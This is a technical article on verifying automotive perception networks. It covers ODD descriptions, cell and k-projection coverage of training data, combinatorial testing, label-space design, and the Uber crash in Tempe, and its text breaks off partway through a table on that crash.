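# Input coverage and out-of-distribution handling in the safety verification of automotive perception networks

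## Perception networks and what verification asks of them

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a car's camera, lidar (a laser rangefinder) or radar into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The rest of the driving software uses these descriptions to brake and steer. Engineers build and test the network on a finite set of examples, but on the road it will receive inputs that are not in that set. Input coverage concerns whether the examples span what the vehicle may meet. Some inputs will be unlike any of the examples, and out-of-distribution handling means flagging them while the car is moving and responding safely.

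### Inputs, outputs and labels

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a literature review combined with workshops in the Swedish car industry, reports that front-facing cameras are the most common source of input. A camera image reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and a lidar scan as a cloud of points in space. Cameras do badly in low light and bad weather, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025). Lidar works by day and night but does badly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and its points can be too sparse to pick up small objects. The conditions that deserve most attention in a data set therefore depend on the sensor that recorded it.

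A classification network gives one answer for the whole input, such as that an image contains a pedestrian. An object detection network puts a box around each object and names its class, and a semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Driving requires the locations of objects as well as their classes, so *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of failure sources by engineers at Bosch, leaves out plain classification. Detection and segmentation are also much harder to check. An image of only 100 pixels, with 10 possible classes for each, has 10^100 possible segmentations, which is too many to check one by one.

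A label is the correct answer that annotators attach to an input, such as a class name, a box, a mask over certain pixels, or sometimes a velocity. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the difference.

Developers split the labelled data three ways. The training set is the largest part, and they use it only to adjust the weights. They use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings such as its size. They keep the test set back until the end and use it to estimate how the finished network will do on new data. A good score on the training set proves little, since a network can fit details of those images that do not recur in others.

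### Scenes, sensors and the operational design domain

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use a notation that distinguishes driving situations from the data recorded in them. The symbols are slightly simplified here. Let Ω be the set of all situations a car could meet, and let w be one of them, such as a street with a cyclist waiting at a crossing. The sensor function S maps w to the observed input x = S(w), which is an image if the sensor is a camera. Each x has a label y from the label space L, the set of all answers that annotators and the network may give. Detection has one such answer per object, and segmentation has one per pixel. The data set D consists of the pairs (x, y) that developers have collected. The network is a function F from inputs to labels.

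S loses information. For example, a child behind a parked van is part of w but absent from x. The label space also depends on the sensor, as Schmidt and colleagues point out. A radar return, for instance, contains no colour information, so "red light" makes no sense as a label for a radar-only network.

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a new input that, together with its label, has a probability close to zero under the distribution of the collected data. By this definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers have trained the network on enough foggy images. They criticize an earlier taxonomy for listing traffic jams as an anomaly, since the first conditionally automated cars from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

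A perception network only has to work in the part of Ω that falls within the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, time of day and traffic, for which engineers designed the driving function. The usual definition comes from SAE International's standard J3016. The input domain X is the set of all S(w) for situations w inside the ODD, and F has to give acceptable answers on all of X.

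Engineers describe the ODD in human terms, but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues use a single intersection as an example. A description of lanes, signs and traffic participants is enough for route planning, but a camera network would also need illumination, colours and textures described, and at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. They conclude that an ODD can only ever be a coarse description, useful mainly for planning where and when to record. The recordings then have to capture the unspecified detail by chance, which favours real roads over a test track or a simulator. The world also changes while the description stays fixed. Electric scooters appeared after teams had assembled many of the existing data sets, and a detector trained on those would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

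### Why the ordinary checks say little about a network

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. In verification they check a piece of work against the specification from the step before. In validation they check that the result does its job in the setting where people will use it. (The validation set of machine learning is a different thing with an unlucky name.)

The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers list the hazards and grade each from A to D by severity, exposure and the driver's ability to prevent harm. They then derive safety goals, refine those into software requirements, and show by review and test that the software meets them, with more rigour at higher grades. Part 6 covers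 the software work. The standard does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024 and has since marked it for revision, but no new edition has come out in 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a post by a certification company, put the third edition no earlier than 2027, with artificial intelligence among its topics.

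One of the methods in Part 6 is structural coverage. Testers record which statements their tests have executed (roughly, line coverage) and which way each decision went (branch coverage). A stricter variant, MC/DC, requires them to show that every condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Structural coverage is informative in ordinary software because a programmer wrote each branch to handle some case, so an unexecuted branch is an untested case.

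The code that runs a trained network does not list the cases the network must handle. It performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, and processing a single photograph can execute almost all of it. The same tests would give about the same line coverage whether the weights were carefully trained or random, although a network with random weights cannot tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Borg and colleagues accordingly count exhaustive coverage testing and source-code review among the techniques that do not carry over to networks. Researchers have since proposed structural measures designed for networks, such as counting activated neurons.

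The deeper problem is that there is no specification to verify against. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through the software requirements of ISO 26262 one at a time, in the edition then in force, and repeatedly faced the problem of defining a pedestrian. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian, but so is a person in a wheelchair. Anything over eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, but neither are many shorter things. Such rules identify some pedestrians and exclude some other objects, but they don't fully define the category. By contrast, engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", and Salay and Czarnecki would have them program it conventionally and keep machine learning for the rest.

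They also scored what share of the standard's recommended methods remains usable, giving highly recommended methods double weight. With no specification but a model whose workings people can read, the share was 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. With a specification but an unreadable model, the shares were 0.26 and 0.97. A perception network usually has neither a full specification nor readable workings, so its shares can be no higher than 0.26 and 0.52.

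A large training set is not enough to verify that a perception network meets its specification. The specification covers infinitely many inputs, but the training set covers only the inputs it contains, and training has already fitted the network to those.

### Where the coverage requirement came from

Developers cannot completely specify how a perception network should behave. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests that they specify the data instead, then check the data they gather against that specification. No data set is complete either, but coverage can stand in for completeness, as it already does when testers choose cases for ordinary software.

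In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki turned this into a two-part requirement for training, validation and test data. The data must sufficiently cover the input domain, and they must cover it more densely where the risk is higher, so that the network errs less often on the inputs where errors do most harm. Salay and Czarnecki did not quantify "sufficiently", but they pointed to black-box software testing as a method, in which testers partition the input domain into groups that should produce similar behaviour and draw samples from combinations of those groups.

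The risk clause conflicts with standard machine learning practice. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation occurs) and severity. Standard training counts every example equally, so a situation influences the network in proportion to how often it appears in the data, regardless of severity. Developers can account for severity by weighting dangerous cases more heavily or by collecting more of them than would occur in normal driving.

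In the 2017 paper, Salay and his co-authors judged it unlikely that more or better training data could ever bring the error rate low enough for functions with a high safety grade, and they called for redundancy around the network. The 2018 report added that software could check for novel inputs during driving and trigger an emergency fallback.

Two functional-safety experts wanted something similar. For *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) sent them a list of the software techniques that ISO 26262 requires at grade D, together with comments by Salay's group. Both experts answered in writing. The researchers then interviewed them separately, for 48 and 30 minutes, and reported the recommendations they had in common. The experts wanted requirements to cover the training process and the network's design, because an engineer learns so little from inspecting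 its connections. They thought existing tools could measure branch coverage but considered the result irrelevant. They cared instead about whether a slight change in the input causes a large change in the output. They also asked for tests that detect when a model is uncertain or outside its training domain.

The views of two people are weak evidence of what an industry thinks, and Henriksson and colleagues present the study as a first step. Borg and colleagues also concluded from their workshops that ISO 26262 largely contradicts the nature of deep networks, but Borg and Englund worked on both studies, so the support is only partly independent.

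### Two newer standards

A perception network can miss a pedestrian even when all its hardware and code work as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers such hazards, which arise from functional insufficiencies, meaning incomplete specifications or components that do not perform well enough. It excludes faults as ISO 26262 defines them. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the standard's causal chain with a stop sign. They attribute a weakness in the sign detector (the functional insufficiency) to the brittleness of deep networks. When there is an adversarial patch in the scene (the triggering condition), the detector misses the sign (the output insufficiency), and the car may drive on. Under the standard, developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep monitoring vehicles in the field. The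 2022 edition is still current, but ISO opened work on a draft of the next one on 3 July 2026.

Neither standard focuses on data sets. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both for components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It sets no detailed pass criteria, on the grounds that applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead, it gives principles for developers to build an assurance argument for their own project, with separate clauses on data, on verification and validation, and on measures during operation. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full standard. ISO has published no new edition in 2026 but marked the document for revision on 10 February. Its work programme now includes a multi-part ISO 8800, with a part on vocabulary and another on general requirements both listed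 under the date 7 October 2026. A project entry at DIN, the German standards institute, titled *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, gives 2 June as the start date of a companion technical report.

### The dataset properties

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties from which developers derive data requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Arguments about coverage rely mostly on three of them.

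Abbaspour and colleagues consider a data set complete if it contains all the elements it should, including metadata, and covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and the plausible disturbances of the data. In their example, a data set is incomplete because it has no night images, although the car is meant to drive at night. Salay and Czarnecki had earlier asked for something similar.

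Representativeness is about proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as the relationship between the distribution of the data and the real-world conditions the data are meant to model. The same paper treats completeness as a local or procedural aspect of data quality, closer to checking for empty fields, so "completeness" does not have one settled meaning in the field.

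Completeness in the wider sense can conflict with representativeness. A million frames drawn at random from ordinary commuting would represent commuting well but might include only three of a wheelchair user in snow. Adding ten thousand more such frames would make the set more complete but less representative. The risk clause is a reason to add them. Developers can achieve both aims if they record how often each condition occurs on the road and reweight their test results to match, but they may not know these frequencies for the rarest conditions.

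Independence means that no information leaks between the training, validation and test sets. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so putting one in the training set and the next in the test set partly tests the network on what it was trained on. Filming everything on the same streets in the same weather has a similar effect. Such leaks inflate every later coverage figure. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving data sets whose training and test recordings often revisit the same places. When the researchers split the data by location, the performance of map-building networks dropped significantly.

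An engineer can't use any of these definitions to decide when to stop collecting data. A team that has to show its network finds pedestrians in a city at night must decide which combinations of light, weather and street count as separate conditions, and check that each has examples. It must also decide which labels annotators may use, and what they should do with a person on a scooter if the list has no label for one. Pedestrians crouch, turn away and disappear behind parked cars, so the team must specify which views the data should include. It needs a reason for deciding how many examples of a condition are enough, whether that is 50 or more than 5,000. The car will eventually encounter something that these choices don't cover, so the team must also decide how the car will detect such an input and what it will do then.

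## Dividing the input domain and counting what is covered

To count what their data cover, engineers usually follow the partitioning method from software testing. They list the conditions in the ODD, split each condition into a few values, and treat every combination of values as a cell. They strike out the combinations that cannot occur and decide how many examples each remaining cell needs. Then they tag every image with its values and count the images in each cell.

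### Listing the conditions

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for describing an ODD, sorts the conditions under three headings. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including the road's type, lanes, edges, signs and surface, as well as junctions, traffic lights, movable bridges and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Developers must compare their test scenarios with the ODD definition to analyse how much of the test space those scenarios cover.

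The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its own taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020, and it informed ISO 34503. The new edition, described in BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), drops the superseded content and is a guide to applying the ISO standard. The draft's scope statement, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, mentions detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

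Many of these conditions are continuous, so somebody has to choose boundaries. Rain might be divided into "none", "light" and "heavy", with thresholds in millimetres per hour. The choice of boundaries affects every coverage figure calculated from them.

### Cells, constraints and weights

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) formalized the procedure. Each condition i is a function C_i that assigns an image d one of a few numbered values. With n conditions, the image belongs to the cell c = (C_1(d), ..., C_n(d)). Testers call images in the same cell equivalent because they expect the network to handle them the same way.

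Constraints are logical rules that remove impossible cells. For example, if a road has only one lane in each direction, the car cannot be in the second lane.

Weights are a way to put numbers on Salay and Czarnecki's demand for denser data where the risk is higher. Experts give each value j of condition i a whole-number weight W_i(j). The number of images a cell needs, W(c), is normally the product of the weights of its values, though Cheng and colleagues also allow the sum or the maximum. If N(c) is the number of images that the data set D has in cell c, then cell coverage is

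cov(D) = Σ min(N(c), W(c)) / Σ W(c)

with both sums running over all the cells that the constraints allow. Because of the minimum, a surplus in one cell cannot make up for a shortage in another.

The paper gives a small example with three conditions of three values each. Suppose they are weather (0 dry, 1 rain, 2 snow), light (0 day, 1 dusk, 2 night) and road (0 motorway, 1 rural, 2 city). Of the six images, three are in cell (2,0,2), a snowy city by day, two are in (1,1,1), a rural road in the rain at dusk, and one is in (0,2,0), a dry motorway at night. With every weight set to one, the images fill 3 of 27 cells, so coverage is 11%.

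If snow and city each have weight 3 instead, a snowy city needs 3 × 3 = 9 images, whatever the light, and the requirement over all cells rises to 75 images. The data contain five of these (three from the snowy city and one from each of the other two cells), so coverage falls to 5/75, or 1/15. The paper gives 1/13, an arithmetic error.

Because the weights are multiplied, the experts cannot raise the weight of one combination alone. If wet roads and low sun are dangerous mainly together, the experts have to raise the weight of wet roads, low sun, or both. That also raises the requirement for every other cell with a reweighted value, including harmless ones.

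Coverage can also rise without any new images. Cheng and colleagues add a constraint to their example that reduces the number of cells from 27 to 21, and coverage with the same six images is then 3/21. An engineer who wrongly rules out a rare combination therefore raises the figure by hiding a gap. Merging values can also raise coverage. Treating rain and snow as one value, "wet", reduces the original 27 cells to 18 and raises coverage from 11% to 17%. Two teams can compare their percentages only if they have divided the domain in the same way.

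The count also depends on the tags. People can tag images by hand, but this is slow for a large data set. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* instead uses foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data) to tag images along dimensions that people chose beforehand. An algorithm then searches for combinations of tags on which the network under test does badly. The workflow also includes a step to deal with wrong tags. The evaluation used four data sets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes and BDD100k.

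Such errors matter most in rare cells. Suppose 200 out of 100,000 images show snow, and a tagger marks all 200 as snowy but also marks 1% of the others. Of the 1,198 images it marks as snowy, 998 contain no snow.

### Counting pairs and triples

Full cell coverage soon becomes unattainable. Twenty conditions of three values each give 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 cells, and even at weight one every cell needs its own image. Cheng and colleagues therefore count smaller combinations. They choose a small number k, go through every set of k conditions, and ignore the other conditions each time. For k = 2, they check whether the data contain every pair of values, such as snow at night, on any kind of road. They call the result k-projection coverage:

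cov_k(D) = Σ_Δ Σ_v min(N_Δ(v), W_Δ(v)) / Σ_Δ Σ_v W_Δ(v)

Here Δ runs over all sets of k conditions, and v over the combinations of values that those conditions can take together. N_Δ(v) is the number of images that show v, and W_Δ(v) is the product of the k weights. If k equals the number of conditions, the formula reduces to cell coverage.

For the six images above, the results are as follows.

| What the team counts | Every weight 1 | Every weight 2 |
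|---|---|---|
| Single values (k = 1) | 9/9 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| Pairs (k = 2) | 9/27 = 33% | 18/108 = 17% |
| Full cells (k = 3) | 3/27 = 11% | 6/216 = 3% |

The data contain every kind of weather, light and road, so a team that counted only single values (weight one) would stop collecting. But there is no image of snow at night, a gap the team would find by counting pairs of values.

The number of pairs also grows much more slowly than the number of cells. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, each with nine possible value pairs, which makes 1,710 value pairs to cover. They form 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each, or 30,780 in total (the paper misprints this as 10,260). Every image shows one value of each condition, so it covers 190 of the 1,710 value pairs. A team that can choose its scenes therefore needs far fewer than 1,710 images.

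Constraints make coverage harder to calculate. Full cell coverage requires counting the cells the rules allow, which means counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This problem is #P-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Coverage of pairs or triples only requires checking whether each one can occur in some allowed scene, and each check can stop at the first such scene. A single check can still be slow in the worst case, but the number of checks stays manageable. Without constraints, no checks are needed and the calculation is fast.

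### Choosing and generating the missing scenes

Once a team knows which combinations are missing, it tries to cover them with as few new scenes as possible, since each may take a lot of manual work. If the goal is only to cover individual values, and the values can be combined freely, the following procedure gives the smallest possible set. The computer builds a scene by taking one under-represented value from each condition, and repeats this until every value appears in enough scenes.

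Choosing scenes to cover triples of conditions is much harder. Cheng and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one additional scene can raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into a data set so that some scene fills a gap in every set of three conditions exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for choosing scenes would therefore also solve a well-known hard problem in logic.

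The tool chooses each new scene with an integer-programming solver, which finds the best setting of many yes-or-no variables. There is one variable for each value of each condition, and the solver must pick exactly one value per condition. There is also a variable for each combination that is still short of images, which counts as "yes" only if the new scene contains all the values in that combination. The solver looks for the scene with the most "yes" combinations, and the tool adds that scene to the data and repeats the process. Taking the best scene at each step does not guarantee the smallest total number of scenes, and the paper leaves choosing several scenes at once to future work.

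The demonstration concerned a detector for cars ahead. It used six conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. Starting from five images, the tool proposed six more. A plug-in for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, set up each scene and took a snapshot, and a generative network could make the simulator's images look more like photographs.

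The resulting eleven images contain all 69 possible pairs of values. However, the six conditions allow 72 full combinations, so at least 61 have no image. The demonstration measured only the growth in coverage, not how well a detector performed on the new scenes.

Real recordings of dangerous situations depend on chance and can put people at risk, so Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose using the safety requirements to find gaps in a data set and filling them with synthetic data. A synthetic image is a fair substitute for a real one only if the network responds to both in much the same way, which a coverage count does not measure.

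### Are pairs enough?

Software testers used combinatorial testing long before anyone applied it to driving data. They build a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters, because they assume that most failures involve interactions among only a few parameters. For example, if a program crashes whenever a certain printer is used with a certain paper size, a set of tests that covers all pairs of values will expose the fault, whatever the other settings are.

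Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets*, applied the method to the design and analysis of image data at Bosch. Their pedestrian detector had to handle differences in clothing, body size, time of day, intersection, background and weather, and they considered it infeasible to build a test set with every combination. They modeled the domain and used combinatorial testing to select combinations from it, then evaluated the approach on an internal use case and two public data sets. They expected to extend the test set in rounds as experience with the network or new uses revealed further conditions.

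It is less clear that a network fails in the way the method assumes. A lane detector might cope with fog and motion blur separately but fail when they occur together, or it might fail only when three effects occur at once. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) offers some evidence. The tool it presents, TestifAI, applies edits such as blur or darkening to test images, each at a severity from 0 to 5. The score for a combination is the share of images that the network still gets right. With three kinds of edit there are 6^3 = 216 combinations. At most two edits are active in 91 of them, and all three in the other 125.

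Because the edits often interact, the score for a combination can differ from the product of its single-edit scores, which for scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Arif and colleagues therefore run the 91 simpler tests and train a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on the outcomes to predict the other 125 scores. To check the predictions, they also ran every combination on five networks, including an object detector tested on 1,000 images of city driving and a classifier tested on 12,630 images of German traffic signs.

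More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones, although this count includes tests used to train the forest. The overall error was below 7%, and the tool needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network than exhaustive testing. Arif and colleagues also looked at the harshest region, where all three edits had a severity of at least 3. None of those tests was used for training, and the largest error in the region's average score was 0.109. The tool did similarly well with four kinds of edit, and training it on tests with one or two edits worked better than training it on the same number picked at random.

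These results are good support for using pairs to save effort, but weaker support for a safety argument, because an error of 0.109 could mean that a network gets 60% of images right where the tool predicted 71%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can be wrong when three effects interact in a way that no pair reveals, and recommend some three-way tests if a team suspects this. Edited images also differ from real conditions. For example, darkening a daytime photograph does not add lit headlights or their reflections on a wet road.

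### Differences inside a cell

A common objection to coverage is that failures may remain undetected even when the table is full, because images in the same cell can differ in ways that affect the network's output. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, accept this and treat every cell as provisional. For example, experts might believe that a detector will find the car ahead in any image of a straight road in sunny weather, until it misses a white car in a recording of a straight, sunny road covered in snow.

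Cheng and Yan define believed equivalence to mean that any two test images in the same cell must get the same verdict, such as "detected correctly". When a new image breaks this rule, engineers have to either correct the network or conclude that the cell was too coarse. If the cell was too coarse, they split a value (for example, into white cars and cars of other colours) or add a condition (such as whether there is snow on the road).

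The repair leaves few new combinations to cover if the team counts pairs. If the team splits one value in two in the earlier list of 20 conditions with three values each, both halves must appear with each of the three values of the other 19 conditions. The existing images already cover at least one half of every such pair, so at most 19 × 3 = 57 pairs are newly missing. If the team counts full cells instead, up to 3^19 cells, more than a billion, are newly missing.

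But someone has to find the contradicting image first. A data set with one image per cell passes Cheng and Yan's test automatically, since no cell contains a second image to contradict the first. Detecting variation inside a cell therefore requires a weight above one. How large the weight must be is a statistical question that depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out.

Testers can also search a cell for failures instead of sampling it at random. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) starts with simulated scenes that cover every pair of values for 16 parameters. An optimiser then adjusts the continuous quantities in those scenes towards the borderline between a collision and a near miss, with a limit of 200 simulations per trial. The paper concludes that this combination can be useful, especially when nobody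 would have guessed the difficult mix of settings. This partly answers the objection about variation, because a team can put more images in each cell, search the cell for failures, and split it when it finds one.

### Conditions nobody listed

The other half of the objection, that the list may omit a condition, is harder to answer. If snow on the road is not on the list, no cell represents it, and coverage can reach 100% without including any snowy roads. ISO 34503 acknowledges that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition will not cover everything in the place where the vehicle will drive. It calls for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD, but the boundary that the vehicle monitors also omits any condition missing from the definition.

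Developers can extend the list with CV-HAZOP, a checklist that Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, at the Austrian Institute of Technology, created for judging existing image data and planning new test sets. It came out of a risk analysis and has more than 1,000 entries for what *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* calls visual hazards. This is a much better starting point than a brainstorm, but the list is still finite and may omit hazards. It also gives developers far more to cover. If each of 1,000 hazards is either present or absent, there are already 1,998,000 pairs of hazard states.

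Another option is to measure how well the list of categories fits the recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) cites work by de Gelder and colleagues that distinguishes the share of the ODD that the recordings cover from the share of the recordings that the list covers. If the second share is low, the list is missing categories. Braat and colleagues worked on planning software, which chooses the car's path, not on perception. They searched about 250,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing, and labelled a scene "unknown" if it matched none.

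This check works only if a scene can fall outside the list. In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, every image has some value for every condition. An image of a sunny street with a mattress in the road counts as "sunny, straight, two lanes", so the team gets no warning about the mattress. An "other" value would help if the people or models tagging the images used it.

A more ambitious reply is to derive the conditions from the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this at the German Aerospace Center. They treat each recorded state as a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as speed or altitude. Around each point i they place a bell-shaped function α_i, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. They combine all of these into a single score:

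α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − α_i(x))

A state x belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some valid records and choose a value that excludes at most a small share of them, such as 10%. The functions that determine the score are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated records. If developers know of states that should be outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the functions that give those states high scores until they score below the threshold.

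Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known true ODDs, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. With the threshold set for 10% exclusion, however, it accepted only 59% of the valid states for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because large parts of the ODD were missing from the recordings.

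The method is good at finding forbidden combinations. In another test, they removed a region from the vertical system's ODD and measured how often different methods wrongly accepted states from it. Drawing the smallest convex shape around the data gave an error rate of 54.7%. Their method's error rate was 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when they added examples from the region.

The method identifies which combinations of recorded parameters occur, but someone must still choose the parameters, so it does not answer the objection about unlisted conditions. If the log has no entry for snow on the road, snowy and clear roads can have identical coordinates. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Valid conditions that are absent from the data end up outside the ODD, and unsafe conditions that are present stay inside. They intend the method to support expert judgement, not to replace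 the experts' list.

Using such an ODD to judge coverage is also circular, because the data cover it almost by construction. If a team logs snowfall as a variable but never records any snow, the resulting ODD excludes snow, whereas a list written by experts would show an empty cell for it. Excluding snow is acceptable if the car then stays out of it, which requires the car to have some way of recognising snow.

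## Labelling the full label space

A network can fail to recognise something on the road even when the data set fills every cell. If it fails to react to a person on a mobility scooter, for example, the labels could have caused the failure in any of four ways.

| Failure | What the network learns | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing class: no label on the list fits the rider | To give riders the nearest available label, or to ignore them | Compare the list with the hazard analysis, and review objects that annotators could not place |
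| Rare class: the label exists, but has only a dozen examples | To recognise riders who resemble those few | Count examples and measure performance for each class |
| Missing label: annotators overlooked the rider | That this part of the image is background | Have other annotators search the whole image again |
| Wrong label: annotators called the rider a car | To confuse the two, if the mistake recurs | Have several people label the same object and compare |

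A missing class is hard to notice because a typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the labels on its list. If the list contains only "car", "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background", those four share the full probability whatever the object looks like, and one of them may get 95%. Counting examples per class does not reveal the omission, because the count includes only the listed classes.

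A missing label harms both training and testing. If the network correctly detects an unlabelled rider during training, the algorithm treats the detection as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to suppress it. In testing, the same correct detection lowers the network's score.

A common class can also contain rare cases. Abrecht and colleagues point out that data sets usually contain fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians. If both have the label "pedestrian", a count of 50,000 pedestrians does not show how many use wheelchairs, so annotators need to record the wheelchair as an extra attribute.

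Some labelling errors matter more than others. A little random noise in the training labels can even help a network generalize, according to Abrecht and colleagues, but a network trained on consistent mistakes learns to repeat them. Mistaking a person for road is also more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck.

### Deriving the list from hazards

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose starting from the hazard analysis to determine which facts the car has to perceive and how much uncertainty about each is acceptable in a given situation. For example, slight roughness in the road affects only comfort, but a big pothole affects safety. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, and they add attributes that matter for driving, such as pose, movement and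 activity.

One way to divide the label space is to give two objects separate labels whenever the car should respond to them differently. Buses and trucks can share a label if the car only has to keep its distance from them, but they need separate labels if the car should expect passengers to step out from behind a stopped bus.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe two methods that can help engineers look for gaps. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. For trailers, "no" would prompt them to ask what happens if the label list has no trailer label. The car might try to pull in between a van and its trailer. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. But HAZOP relies on expert judgement, and fault tree analysis needs an already identified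 hazard.

Annotators can reveal gaps that the experts missed. Czarnecki and Salay suggest using disagreement between annotators to measure how ambiguous a concept is. If half the annotators label e-scooter riders "pedestrian" and the other half "cyclist", the team needs a clearer rule or a new class.

### Rules for borderline cases

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorts annotation errors in automotive data into 18 kinds and attributes accuracy problems largely to unclear instructions and technical inconsistencies in labelling. Written definitions are the obvious remedy, and Cordts, Omran and colleagues used them both to guide annotators and to check the results in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016).

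To distinguish a "person" from a "rider", Cityscapes annotators imagine the human moving one metre. Someone who would walk is labelled a person, and someone who would use a device is labelled a rider. Someone pushing a bicycle is therefore a person, while someone in a wheelchair is a rider.

Other projects define pedestrians differently. Salay and Czarnecki count a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public driving data set, and counted only people who were standing, walking or running. A team that merges data sets without reconciling these definitions trains its network on contradictory labels for wheelchair users.

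Penquitt and colleagues also split the question "Is this a pedestrian?" into two easier ones. Eleven annotators said whether the object was a real human, as opposed to a mannequin or a person on a poster, and eleven said what it was doing. The share who saw a real human is multiplied by the share who saw someone standing or walking to give a soft label, an estimate of the probability that the object is a pedestrian. For example, shares of 10/11 and 8/11 give a soft label of 0.66, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.8.

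Asking both questions took 57 seconds of annotation time per box, compared with 38 for the single question. The single-question method introduced several hundred new errors, and according to the study, low-quality correction can add more errors than it removes.

### "Void" and "other"

Annotators will always meet objects that fit no named class. One common way to handle them is a "void" or "don't care" label, which makes the training and scoring software skip that part of the image. The network gets no correction there, so it may output anything. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists caravans and trailers as classes but treats them as void in evaluation, so a network can get a perfect score without recognising any trailers.

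The network learns to predict "other" as a real class, using whatever objects annotators happened to put there, perhaps fallen branches, shopping trolleys and loose tyres, so it may still label a mattress as "road". Teams should therefore regularly review what has been labelled "other" and "void". If 300 of the 2,000 objects under "other" are mobility scooters, they need their own class. If the hazard analysis requires a class that annotators have marked as void, the data set is incomplete in the sense of ISO/PAS 8800, even though every pixel has a label.

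### The Tempe crash

An "other" label is only useful if the rest of the driving software responds to it safely. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software could classify an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

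| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
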